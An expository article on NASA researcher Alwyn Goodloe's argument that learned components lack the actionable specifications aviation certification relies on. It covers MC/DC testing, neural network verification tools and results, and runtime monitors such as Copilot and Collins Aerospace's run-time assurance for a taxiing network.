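# Alwyn Goodloe on certifying machine learning in aircraft

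## How aircraft software is approved, and Goodloe's part in it

Software certification in civil aviation is how an authority determines that the programs aboard an aircraft are safe enough to fly. In the United States, that authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). To win its approval, developers have to write down what a program should do, check that description, and show that the finished code does this and nothing else. Good performance in trials is not enough. Machine learning fits this process badly because a learned component, a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from hand-written logic, may have no written description of what it should do. Alwyn Goodloe, a computer scientist at NASA, centres his argument about machine learning in aircraft on this gap.

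Goodloe works in the formal methods group at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that a system has a stated property. Goodloe, Munoz and Perez trace the group to the 1970s and its early work on fault-tolerant avionics in *Formal Methods for Space at NASA Langley*. Goodloe's NASA page lists fault-tolerant computing, algorithms for managing airspace and runtime verification (checking a program while it runs) among his research areas. He also co-created Copilot, a tool that generates runtime monitors. His 2008 doctorate from the University of Pennsylvania dealt mainly with network security.

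In 2020 he was one of two NASA members of an industry project on machine learning run by the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute, a research cooperative at Texas A&M University. The other participants included the FAA, Airbus, Boeing, Collins Aerospace, Embraer, GE Aviation, Honeywell, Saab and Thales. The project produced *AFE 87*, by Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020). *AFE 87* contains the conclusions of the whole group and does not identify any view as Goodloe's own.

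Goodloe sets out his own position in three places. The earliest is probably a slide deck, *Assurance of Conventional and Machine Learning Systems*, which has a NASA report number from 2021 but gives no date or occasion. His fullest statement as sole author is a paper, *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, which he presented on 31 October 2022 in a workshop on assured autonomy at ISSRE (2022), a conference on software reliability. Phil Laplante of Penn State chaired the workshop, and Goodloe sat on its committee. In September 2023 the magazine *Computer* published a version by both men, *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Goodloe and Laplante, 2023), which kept the title and, almost word for word, the abstract. All three present a researcher's views, not NASA policy.

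### From hazard to assurance level

Each of these works starts from how aviation assures conventional software. A manufacturer first tells the FAA that it intends to build an aircraft. For a large transport aeroplane, Goodloe says, the regulators reply with more than 1,500 safety criteria. The company may then argue for the aircraft's safety in its own way or follow guidelines the FAA already accepts.

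A simplified example for the second route is software that unlocks an engine's thrust reverser, which directs thrust forward to slow an aircraft after landing. The software should unlock the reverser only when the pilot has selected reverse thrust and at least one of two sensors indicates weight on the wheels.

Engineers begin with a functional hazard analysis, which is described in ARP4761, a recommended practice from the standards body SAE International. They list the ways the function can fail and grade the effect of each. A thrust reverser that stays locked after landing leaves the crew with less braking. If the engineers find that a reverser unlocking in flight could bring the aircraft down, they classify that failure as catastrophic, which in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) means multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the aeroplane.

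Under the same circular, a catastrophic failure must have an average probability on the order of 1 × 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour, which is about once in a billion hours, or some 114,000 years of continuous flying. In addition, no single failure may have a catastrophic result, and designers must assume that single failures will happen, however unlikely they seem. The FAA treats the probability figure as a guideline that supplements engineering judgement, and a calculation that meets it is not sufficient on its own.

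A preliminary system safety assessment applies these demands to the proposed design. One method, fault tree analysis, starts from the unwanted event and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Here it would soon show that a single fault in the computer might unlock the reverser. The engineers could add a mechanical lock that the computer does not control. They would then have to check that the lock and the computer don't share a weakness, such as a common power supply. Once the design is complete, a final system safety assessment verifies that it meets the safety requirements.

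ARP4754A, a companion document on developing aircraft and their systems, takes in these results and assigns design assurance levels. The levels run from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety, and they set how much evidence the developers must produce. Functions receive a level first, and the individual items of hardware and software that carry them out receive theirs as the design takes shape. (SAE has since revised both documents; Morris and Brat (2025), describing NASA's work on assuring autonomous systems, refer to ARP4761A and ARP4754B.)

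An applicant who substantiates that items are independent can justify a lower level for some of them. Goodloe notes that the benefit of such an architecture generally cannot be measured, so the case for a lower level in the conventional process rests partly on the judgement of the applicant and the authority. He also asks whether the familiar patterns will work for newer and more complex systems.

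Software has an assurance level but no failure rate of its own. Statistical quality control works for physical devices, but Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) say in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that it does not work for software. Exhaustive testing is also impossible, because a complex system has too many states to enumerate. The FAA therefore accepts development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The rigour required depends on how bad a malfunction could be, and the reverser software requires level A.

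### Requirements, traceability and tests

The standards organisation RTCA published DO-178C in 2011 as guidance on what such evidence looks like for airborne software. Developers refine each high-level requirement ("do not unlock the reverser in flight") into low-level requirements that refer to particular signals and values, and then into code. At every step they record which requirement each piece of the design serves. This documented link between requirements, code and tests, which can be followed in both directions, is called traceability. It lets an assessor find requirements that nobody implemented and code that doesn't correspond to any requirement.

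Safety-critical code tends to be simple as well. Goodloe points to coding guidelines that forbid recursion and dynamic memory allocation so that engineers can bound the memory and other resources a program will use. These restrictions limit design choices, and he thinks they keep the assurance task manageable.

Testers must derive their tests from the requirements. Hayhurst and her co-authors, from NASA, Rockwell Collins, Boeing and the FAA, gave two reasons for this when they wrote about the predecessor standard, DO-178B, and both apply equally to its successor. A tester who works from the code tends to take whatever the code does as the expected result, and cannot notice a requirement that the programmer forgot, because there is no code for it.

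Tests that cover every requirement can still leave some code unexecuted. Developers measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the requirements-based tests exercised. If a line never ran, a test or requirement may be missing, or the code may perform a function that nobody intended. The coverage measures are stricter for more critical software levels. Statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once, and decision coverage requires every decision to come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The table lists the FAA's failure classes and targets alongside Goodloe's level letters and the coverage that Hayhurst and colleagues give for each.

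| Failure class | Level | Target per flight hour | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | order of 10⁻⁹ or less | statement, decision, MC/DC |
| Hazardous | B | order of 10⁻⁷ or less | statement, decision |
| Major | C | order of 10⁻⁵ or less | statement |
| Minor | D | order of 10⁻³ or less, no calculation needed | none |
| No safety effect | E | none | none |

### MC/DC on a small example

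In the vocabulary of the standard, a condition is a true-or-false expression with no logical operator in it, and a decision is built from conditions. The reverser logic is the decision "A and (B or C)", where A stands for the pilot's selection and B and C for the two wheel sensors. As Hayhurst and colleagues quote the definition, MC/DC has four parts:

- every entry and exit point of the program has run at least once;
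- every condition has taken both values;
- every decision has taken both values;
- each condition has independently affected the outcome of its decision.

To show the last, a tester changes one condition, holds the others still, and watches the result change. Four tests are enough here.

| Test | A | B | C | Unlock? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | true | true | false | yes |
| FTF | false | true | false | no |
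| TFF | true | false | false | no |
| TFT | true | false | true | yes |

TTF and FTF differ only in A but give different results, so A affects the result on its own. TTF and TFF show the same for B, and TFT and TFF show it for C.

MC/DC reduces testing more as the number of conditions in a decision grows. A decision with n conditions has 2ⁿ combinations, while MC/DC in general needs a minimum of n + 1 tests. Three conditions therefore have eight combinations but need at least four tests. In a sample of level A software from five avionics units, most decisions had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. At a hundred tests a second, testing every combination of 36 conditions would take about 22 years, while running 37 tests would take less than half a second.

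Goodloe's 2022 summary of MC/DC omits the fourth part of the definition. He was probably abbreviating, since he cites the NASA tutorial, but the other three parts define a weaker measure called condition/decision coverage. For the reverser, two tests would satisfy this measure, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false. Both tests would pass even if the programmer had forgotten the wheel sensors and written just "A". The four MC/DC tests include TFF, which exposes the mistake because the faulty code would unlock the reverser with no weight on the wheels.

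Even full MC/DC can miss an error. Suppose the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "(A and B) or C", so that the second sensor can unlock the reverser without any command from the pilot. All four tests still give the expected answers, and they achieve complete MC/DC on the faulty code. Replacing FTF with FFT, in which only the second sensor reports weight, keeps the coverage complete and catches the fault. Coverage measures how thorough the tests are, but the right answers still have to come from the requirements. A tester who started from the requirement that the pilot must select reverse thrust would have good reason to try FFT.

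### Proof as evidence

A test checks one case at a time, but a formal proof can establish that a property holds for every execution of a program, even when there are too many possible numerical inputs to try. RTCA's DO-333, published in 2011 as the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, lets applicants use such proofs for certification credit, which means the authority counts them as evidence towards meeting the standard's objectives. For the reverser, an engineer might prove that no sequence of inputs unlocks it while both sensors report no weight.

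Goodloe wrote in 2022 that developers were increasingly using formal tools for this purpose. But most software is too large for proof, and the work calls for very specialised staff, as Goodloe and colleagues acknowledge in their account of the Langley group. A proof also needs a precise statement of the property, just as a test needs an expected result. Goodloe calls a requirement this precise an actionable specification, and he complains that nobody knows how to write one for many learned components.

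### Why Goodloe thinks the system has worked

These methods have to match a very good safety record. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) puts the fatality risk for commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million sectors (single flights from take-off to landing). At that rate, a person could take one flight a day for about 25,000 years, on average, before being in a fatal accident.

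Goodloe does not credit this to any special skill at writing software. He says engineers are very good at building complex programs that work 95 per cent of the time, but less good at building ones that are ultra-reliably safe. His slides list four answers under the heading "What has saved us in the past?" Aircraft had little safety-critical software. That software had simple designs and predictable behaviour. Verification and certification were enormously expensive. Aircraft also had non-software backups, such as hardware interlocks and human intervention.

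Aircraft also rely on redundancy. They may carry three copies of a system, or pair a computer that commands with another that monitors it. Designers can make the two computers dissimilar so that one mistake does not disable both. Goodloe adds that when everything else fails, well-trained pilots do "an amazing job to save the day".

His list is an experienced engineer's explanation, without data to separate the effect of costly verification from that of simple designs or good pilots. Accident rates also reflect maintenance, air traffic control and weather forecasting. His explanation does fit the process described above, in which the mechanical lock on the reverser contributes as much to safety as the tests on its code. The first two of his conditions were already weakening before machine learning arrived. The same slide shows software growing in size and complexity from the Boeing 747-200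 to the 777, and he observes that every sector of aerospace now relies increasingly on software for safety-critical functions.

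## Why Goodloe thinks learned components defeat the usual checks

In Goodloe's account of an actionable specification, ψ describes the conditions in which a system S starts, and φ describes what must hold when it finishes. S is functionally correct if, whenever ψ is true and S runs, it terminates in a state where φ is true, so anyone who can write φ can also work out what counts as wrong behaviour. For the thrust reverser, ψ could be that the computer has a pilot selection and two sensor readings, and φ that it sends the unlock command only when "A and (B or C)" is true.

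Machine learning does not begin with a φ. In supervised learning, probably the most common kind proposed for safety-critical systems, engineers collect inputs labelled with the right outputs. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the network's numerical parameters until its outputs fit the labels.

Goodloe's example is a program that names the birds in photographs. Its developers may have many gigabytes of labelled pictures, but they could not define a cardinal or a hummingbird in terms of pixels. The best φ they could offer is "answer 'cardinal' if the picture shows a cardinal", and there is no formula for "the picture shows a cardinal". The labels give the right answers for those pictures, but countless functions match all of the labels and disagree on other pictures, and the correct function cannot be identified from the labelled pictures alone.

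### Two classes of use

Goodloe applies this argument to only some machine learning. His slides separate functions that engineers could also build conventionally from functions that they have no idea how to build any other way. For the first kind, a learned version may use fewer resources or perform better, and engineers can derive a specification from what they already know. He mentions fuel management, where a network might need much less computing power, and ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that gives an aircraft horizontal and vertical manoeuvres. His main example of the second kind is perception. Builders of autonomous aircraft want to use machine learning for perception because nothing else performs as well, but their only specification is a large data set.

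Darren Cofer, an engineer at Collins Aerospace, makes almost the same distinction in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). Where a conventional alternative exists and learning only saves memory or computing time, he thinks engineers may be able to show that a network has no unintended behaviour. He regards perception as the hardest case, because the networks are large and the requirements are poor.

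Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues disagree with Goodloe in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023). They consider it relatively straightforward to specify an object detector's performance, because a limit on its error rate will do. The disagreement is partly about the word "specification". Such a limit caps how often a detector may be wrong over many pictures, and it can support statistical evidence. But a tester cannot use it to check whether the answer for one particular picture is right, and Goodloe's φ has to make that check possible.

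### Testing without an oracle

A tester needs a test oracle, a source of the correct output for a given input. The written requirement is the oracle for the reverser. Developers of a network usually hold back some labelled examples from training and compare the network's outputs with those labels, which gives them an oracle for only those examples. Nobody has precisely defined the right response to other inputs, so Goodloe thinks developers can make a statistical argument at best.

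Coverage measures don't fill the gap. A common one for networks is neuron coverage, which requires the tests to activate every neuron, or unit, at least once. A very small network shows how little this can mean:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between 0 and 1.

ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and each ReLU is one unit. The single test x = 1 activates both units and achieves full coverage, but it gives no information about inputs below 0.5, where the second unit is off and the function behaves differently.

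Neurons lack the clear meaning that a line of conventional code has, so Bensalem and colleagues warn that coverage may not correlate with the property under test. Cofer says that full coverage is too easy to reach and cannot detect missing requirements or insufficient data. He also considers traceability irrelevant, since no neuron or weight represents a design choice that an assessor could trace to a requirement. He allows that engineers could test some simple networks with few inputs at high resolution across their whole operating range, though they would still need to know the right answers.

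### Proving a property of a network

For a network that computes f(x) for inputs x in a bounded set D, the goal of a formal proof is to show

∀x ∈ D, φ(x, f(x)).

In words, the property φ holds between every permitted input and the network's output. For the small network above, let φ be the requirement that the output never exceeds 0.6.

Reluplex and its successor Marabou are solvers that search for a counterexample, here an x between 0 and 1 with f(x) > 0.6. They build on satisfiability modulo theories, a technique for finding values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. If the search rules out every case, the property holds. The first unit is on throughout the range (at x = 0 its output is 0 either way), which leaves two cases:

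- If x ≤ 0.5, the second unit is off and f(x) = x, which is at most 0.5.
- If x ≥ 0.5, the second unit is on and f(x) = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

The output therefore never exceeds 0.5, and the requirement holds.

Each extra unit can be on or off, so it can double the number of cases. A network with 300 units could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Solvers can skip many of them because the input range often determines whether a unit is on or off, as it did for the first unit here. But this isn't guaranteed to eliminate enough cases. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which a network with a single hidden layer encodes 3-SAT, a logic problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

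Abstract interpretation avoids going through the cases by calculating with whole ranges of values. The simplest version uses intervals. The first unit's output lies between 0 and 1 and the second's between 0 and 0.5, so their difference is at most 1. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because intervals don't record that both outputs depend on the same x. The difference could reach 1 only if the first unit were at 1, which happens only at x = 1, while the second was at 0, which happens only for x ≤ 0.5.

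Linear bounds preserve it. Since ReLU(z) is never less than z, f(x) is at most x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5 for every x, which proves the requirement without any case splitting. The most successful tools now use linear bounds and split into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

### Robustness is a specification, but a narrow one

The property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness. A small change to an image, perhaps too small for a person to notice, can make a classifier change its answer. Goodloe gives a common formulation for a network N, a chosen input x₀ and a distance δ:

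∀x. ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ ⇒ N(x) = N(x₀).

Robustness requires every input within distance δ of x₀ to receive the same label as x₀. This is precise enough for a tool to check, and Goodloe thinks it attracts so much research because so few other properties of perception networks are. However, it does not require the label to be right, so a classifier that labeled every picture "cardinal" would be perfectly robust.

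Goodloe therefore says that tools such as Reluplex and DeepPoly, which uses abstract interpretation, don't really help with the main problem. They can check a property once somebody has stated it, but they can't supply the missing definition of a cardinal.

### What a specification makes possible

Collision avoidance is an example of what the same tools can do when engineers know what they want from a network. Liu, Cofer and Osipychev (2023) used Marabou to analyse a Boeing network that steers an aircraft around another and then back to its course. The network has eight inputs, including the distance and angle to the other aircraft, and two hidden layers of 64 units each. Its output sets the rate of turn, up to three degrees per second in either direction. Boeing's engineers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a simulator rewards good outcomes and penalises bad ones, and the network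 had already flown in a controlled experiment with two light aircraft.

The aircraft had to stay at least 2,000 metres apart. To give Marabou a condition it could handle, the three researchers required that the network never choose a turn that brings the aircraft closer when they are exactly 2,000 metres apart. They left out geometries in which the turn-rate limit decides the outcome whatever the network does. Marabou found violations at every sampled angle to the other aircraft.

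They also wrote down the expected manoeuvre for six encounters, such as a head-on approach, and the network did not meet expectations in five of them. Cofer shows one good result, in which the aircraft always turns away from a dangerously close neighbour flying in the same direction. In a robustness check at five points, a change of 0.02 in the scaled inputs could switch the command from a hard left turn to a right turn.

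The researchers attributed the faults to training that had rarely reached these critical situations. They analysed single decisions, so their results do not establish how often a real flight would reach such situations. But they did find faults in a network that had already flown, and they could do so because engineers can express the requirement "keep 2,000 metres apart" mathematically.

This network was a research model separate from ACAS Xu, and the ACAS Xu networks that verification researchers use are also research models. According to Julian and Kochenderfer's *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), the decision logic of the ACAS X family is a large table of numbers, and researchers have trained networks to reproduce such tables in less memory. This is a clear example of a function with a specification, because a tester can compare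 the network's answers with the table's.

Results for such networks have varied. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, found thousands of counterexamples in networks trained on a notional policy. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (2023) contains proofs for five of the 45 ACAS Xu benchmark networks and the logic that switches between them. The proofs cover the aircraft's motion over time and guarantee its safety in every scenario the researchers proposed.

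### Scale and accuracy since 2022

Goodloe wrote in 2022 that proof techniques worked very well on small networks but did not scale. This is now only partly true. At the 2026 verification competition, organisers ran 13 tools on hardware of equal cost, with a time limit for each question. The main track drew its questions from 24 benchmarks, up from 16 in the 2025 competition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A tool could prove a property or produce a counterexample, and the penalty for a wrong answer was 15 times the reward for a right one.

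The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions (94 per cent), proving 1,982 properties and disproving 1,182. Some of the ACAS Xu questions had originally taken days, and others never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions with a limit of about two minutes per question. The winner also proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some allowed only a single pixel to change.

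Seven tools also settled all 62 questions in an aviation benchmark, which used networks from Collins Aerospace that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component. Some of the questions were about whether the estimate stays within an expected range for given sensor readings. This property comes closer than robustness to stating what the function is for.

The results for vision are less encouraging. In a benchmark on recognising traffic signs, the winner found counterexamples to 36 of 45 robustness properties, left nine undecided and proved none. Another benchmark, on a moving camera, seems more relevant to aircraft, but it covers only tiny movements, for example a hundredth of a millimetre.

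The tools make mistakes as well. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the tool in fourth place, and one for the winner. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that others can check. Many of the algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, but a real network rounds its numbers, so an engineer would still need to show that the proof applies to the software on board.

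Goodloe also cited strong evidence that image classifiers could be either robust or accurate, but not both. Results for six networks trained for provable robustness suggest the trade-off is less absolute. In the table, a change of 2/255 means that every pixel value may move by up to two of its 255 steps. Standard accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly, and certified accuracy is the share for which α,β-CROWN could also prove that no permitted change alters the label.

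| Image set and permitted change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

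Making the normal CIFAR-10 network robust against larger changes lowers its standard accuracy from about 84 to 57 per cent. Yet on TinyImageNet the wide network is slightly better on both measures, so a gain in one need not mean a loss in the other, and "not both" was too strong. The wide network's lower certified score in the second row may partly reflect the 14 per cent of questions that timed out. Even the best of these networks has no guarantee for about a third of its test images.

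### When AI writes the proofs

AI has meanwhile greatly reduced the work of formally verifying conventional software, which used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

Specifications were available for these proofs. OpenNET reported in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the project automatically converted existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to make it fail, into formal specifications. Claude then proved that the programs would exit without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. EconoTimes, in *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*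 (2026), adds that the guarantees cover inputs under 64 MB in a modelled computing environment. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, conforms to its published standard, RFC 1950.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to transform the economics of verification. He argued that a language model can make mistakes in a proof without much harm, because a small, trusted checker will reject any invalid proof. But the checker cannot determine whether the proved statement was the one that mattered.

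Researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude to write Vibecheck, a tool for checking networks, in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, where it settled 3,108 questions with no incorrect results.

All this weakens the objection that proof takes too much specialist labour, but it does not affect Goodloe's argument about missing specifications. "Must not crash" is a sensible requirement for almost any program, but a bird classifier could meet it and still misidentify every bird.

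### Looking for a specification in the data

For functions such as perception, Goodloe places his hope in topological data analysis, which uses mathematics to describe the shape of a data set. One of its techniques, persistent homology, helps separate real features of that shape from noise.

If 12 points are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 and a disc grows around each point at the same rate, the discs are at first 12 separate pieces. When they reach a radius of about 0.26, neighbours touch and the pieces join into a ring with a hole in the middle. The hole closes at radius 1. Persistent homology records the radius at which each piece or hole appears and disappears. A hole that lasts from 0.26 to 1 probably reflects the real shape of the data, whereas one that closes almost at once may be an accident of where the points fell. The same method works in many dimensions, so it can treat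 a picture as one point whose coordinates are its pixel values.

Goodloe reasons that in machine learning "the data is the algorithm", so an implementation should respect the data's invariants, which are the persistent features of the data's shape. Engineers could then check those invariants by testing, by proof or while the system runs. In 2022 he called this the best hope for getting actionable specifications from large data sets, but also described it as basic research that would take time to reach industry. He gave no example of an invariant that engineers had turned into a requirement for an aircraft function.

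That conversion looks difficult because an invariant describes a whole cloud of data, while φ has to apply to the output for a single input. Shape may also leave out the meaning of the labels. If the cardinals and the hummingbirds each formed one clump without holes, a classifier that swapped the two names everywhere would preserve both shapes and mislabel every bird. None of the properties that Ladner and colleagues describe for the 2026 competition comes from a topological invariant. This is weak evidence about the field, since a competition favours properties that existing tools can check.

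## Runtime monitoring and operating limits as safeguards

Runtime verification monitors a system as it runs for violations of stated properties and responds when one occurs. Goodloe argues that engineers can use it on systems too complex to prove correct or test fully. He thinks it can help with machine learning because a network will receive new inputs in flight, and a monitor can help stop the network's response from becoming dangerous.

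Goodloe, Scott and Perez formally describe a monitor's check in *An Assured Open-Source Framework for Runtime Verification*. The running system produces a trace τ, a sequence of observed values such as positions and speeds. A specification φ permits a set of traces, L(φ), and the monitor checks whether τ ∈ L(φ). A monitor therefore needs an actionable specification as much as a test or a proof does.

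Goodloe uses two examples to show what a runtime monitor can and cannot check. An autopilot may have to keep an aircraft inside a geofence, a defined boundary in space. If the geofence is a circle of radius R around the launch point, and p is the aircraft's position relative to that point, the property is ‖p‖ ≤ R. A monitor can check this from position data, regardless of how the autopilot chose its course. But no monitor can check that a classifier has correctly recognised a Persian cat, because nobody can write a formula for that property.

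Dutle, Titolo, Goodloe and colleagues (2020) say in *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* that runtime verification cannot enforce correct operation. If a monitor raises an alarm only when a drone reaches its geofence, the drone can't stop in time to stay inside. Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres per second, takes one second to respond and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. It covers 20 metres before braking and 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres while braking, so the monitor has to act at least 70 metres before the fence.

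### How a Copilot monitor works

Goodloe co-created Copilot, a runtime monitoring framework that dates from 2008. It samples a system's data at intervals, so the monitored program needs little change, but it can miss a violation that begins and ends between two samples. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025), which Goodloe co-authored, explains Copilot using a thermostat as an example.

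1. **Input.** A probe supplies a number b from 0 to 255. The monitor converts it to a temperature of (150/255)b − 50 degrees Celsius, which gives a range from −50 to 100.
2. **Specification.** The engineer defines the average of the last five temperatures and two conditions, one for an average below 18 degrees and one for an average above 21.
3. **Generated code.** Copilot translates the specification into C. The program keeps the five temperatures in a fixed array, where each new value overwrites the oldest, so its memory use never grows.
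4. **Trigger.** When a condition is true, the program calls a function that turns the heat on or off. The engineers who build the rest of the system write that function.

The array starts with five values of 19.5. If the probe then supplies 150 and 95 (about 38.2 and 5.9 degrees), the first three steps are as follows.

| Step | Stored temperatures at the check | Average | Response | Value stored afterwards |
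|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.5 five times | 19.5 | none | 38.2 |
| 2 | 19.5 four times, 38.2 | 23.2 | heat off | 5.9 |
| 3 | 19.5 three times, 38.2, 5.9 | 20.5 | none | next reading |

Averaging makes the monitor less sensitive to noise. If the temperature has been steady at 19.5 degrees, a single reading has to rise above 27 or fall below 12 to cause a response. The generated code also checks the average before it stores the new reading, so the response comes one step late. This delay hardly matters in a thermostat, but in an aircraft it reduces the time available to react.

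A monitor can also look ahead. Scott and colleagues wrote one that warns when a drone is no longer "well clear" of another aircraft. Let s be the other aircraft's horizontal position relative to the drone and v its relative velocity. If both keep their course, they are closest after a time

t = −(s · v)/(v · v),

when the distance between them is d = ‖s + tv‖. The horizontal condition is true if the aircraft are already within a distance D, or if d ≤ D and t lies between 0 and a limit T. A similar condition covers altitude, and the alarm requires both.

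Suppose D is 1,000 metres and T is 35 seconds. An intruder at the same altitude is 3,000 metres ahead and 400 metres to the side, and the gap ahead is closing at 100 metres per second. Then t is 30 seconds and d is 400 metres, so the alarm sounds while the aircraft are about three kilometres apart. The same check would work whether a person, a conventional program or a network was steering.

Engineers can write such requirements in structured English. In a project that Dutle and colleagues describe, a NASA tool called FRET translates the English into temporal logic, which expresses how conditions must hold over time, and another tool turns the logic into a Copilot monitor. The wording has to be precise. In their example, they describe a drone's separation setting as 250 feet horizontally "and" 50 feet vertically, but their formal requirement uses "or". With "and", an aircraft 1,000 feet directly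 overhead would violate the rule because it has no horizontal separation.

### Who checks the monitor

A faulty monitor could fail to raise an alarm, or crash and endanger the flight. Scott and colleagues therefore want evidence that the specification expresses what the engineers intended, and separate evidence that the C code correctly implements the specification. Copilot has an interpreter and theorem-proving tools for checking the specification. CopilotVerifier, which the team built in just under a year, checks the code.

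CopilotVerifier proves that the C program behaves like its specification by constructing a bisimulation, a proof that two systems start in matching states and still match after every step. For the thermostat, the five values in the C array must equal the five in the specification's stream of temperatures. CopilotVerifier proves that they match at the start. It then assumes they match at an arbitrary step and proves that they match at the next, and that both versions call the same triggers with the same values. By induction, the two behave alike for as long as the program runs.

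The starting state needs five small proofs and the step needs 44. Of the 44, ten compare stored values, 30 show that the program never reads or writes outside its array, and four concern the triggers. An automatic solver handles them all.

The work exposed bugs in Copilot, including unsafe memory access and incorrect C code. One bug was in the code generated for signum, a function that gives the sign of a number. For an input of 0, the code returned 1, while Copilot's definition gives 0. A monitor that used signum on vertical speed would have treated level flight as a climb. The developers have fixed all the bugs that Scott and colleagues list.

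The proof relies on the compiler Clang and the tools that model the two languages working correctly. CopilotVerifier examines code compiled with optimisation turned off, so users who turn optimisation on for flight have to trust Clang to preserve the program's behaviour. The proof also assumes that the trigger functions, which Copilot doesn't generate, don't corrupt the monitor's memory. For decimal arithmetic, CopilotVerifier by default checks only that both versions perform the same operations in the same order, so it can reject a correct program when the compiler has rearranged a calculation.

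CopilotVerifier also cannot detect a wrong requirement. If the engineer had typed 81 degrees instead of 21, it would have proved that the C code waits for 81.

### The drone monitors at Langley

For years Copilot was a research tool. Its developers flew monitors on test aircraft but, according to Goodloe, Scott and Perez, never argued to flight-safety staff that a monitor reduced a hazard identified in a hazard analysis. Then NASA engineers asked whether Copilot could protect drones against unsafe mode changes and loss of separation. Such monitors would count as critical flight software, which NASA's safety officials must review and approve.

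Scott and colleagues worked with a team at Langley on monitors that flew on drones there. The monitors used data from the drones' other components to warn of dangerous mode changes before they happened. One such change is a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal, which would violate the rule "if the autopilot takes over, GPS must be available".

To justify flying the monitors, the team submitted CopilotVerifier's proof that the C code matched the specification. They also submitted results from randomised tests and memory-measuring tools to show that the monitors used bounded time and memory, and from further randomised tests to show that the monitors would not crash.

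This is good evidence that engineers can make a monitor trustworthy enough to fly, but Scott and colleagues do not identify any of the monitored components as learned, so it is not evidence about machine learning. They also do not report how many warnings were correct or false.

### Checking a vision network with other instruments

Goodloe suggests that even for perception, engineers may be able to specify safe operation through other components of the system. He cites work by Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace on run-time assurance, in which a trusted monitor switches control from an untrusted component to a trusted backup.

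*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes the team's test case, a network that helps an aircraft taxi. It estimates the position of the runway or taxiway centreline from camera images, and the steering follows its estimate. The aircraft as a whole has a clear requirement, "stay on the runway", and conventional instruments can estimate its sideways distance from the centreline without the network.

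| Monitor | Method | Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | adds up velocity over time | preferred source |
| Computer vision | finds the line with conventional edge and pattern detection | when GPS is missing or less accurate; also corrects the GPS position |
| Inertial | adds up measured acceleration over time | when neither of the others is available |
| Network confidence | checks whether the image resembles the training data | to allow recovery after an intervention |

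A selector picks the distance estimate with the highest confidence. Another program, the contingency manager, then tells the aircraft to keep normal speed, slow down or halt, depending on where the aircraft is and where it would stop. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, which avoids some needless stops on the runway. The team generated both programs from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness.

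The team deliberately trained the network badly to imitate unexpected behaviour. One version was trained only on morning images and tested in taxiing at four in the afternoon, while another was trained on afternoon images and tested at noon. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both cases. His slides show that the design can work, but they do not establish how reliably it works because they present individual runs without the number of trials or the rate of missed or unnecessary interventions.

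By 2023, the team had applied the idea to collision avoidance, using a test aircraft and a second aircraft as the intruder. Cofer describes software that predicts the test aircraft's path under the network's plan and under a conventional backup plan, compares both paths with the intruder's predicted path, and selects a plan. The demonstrations again included an intentionally defective network.

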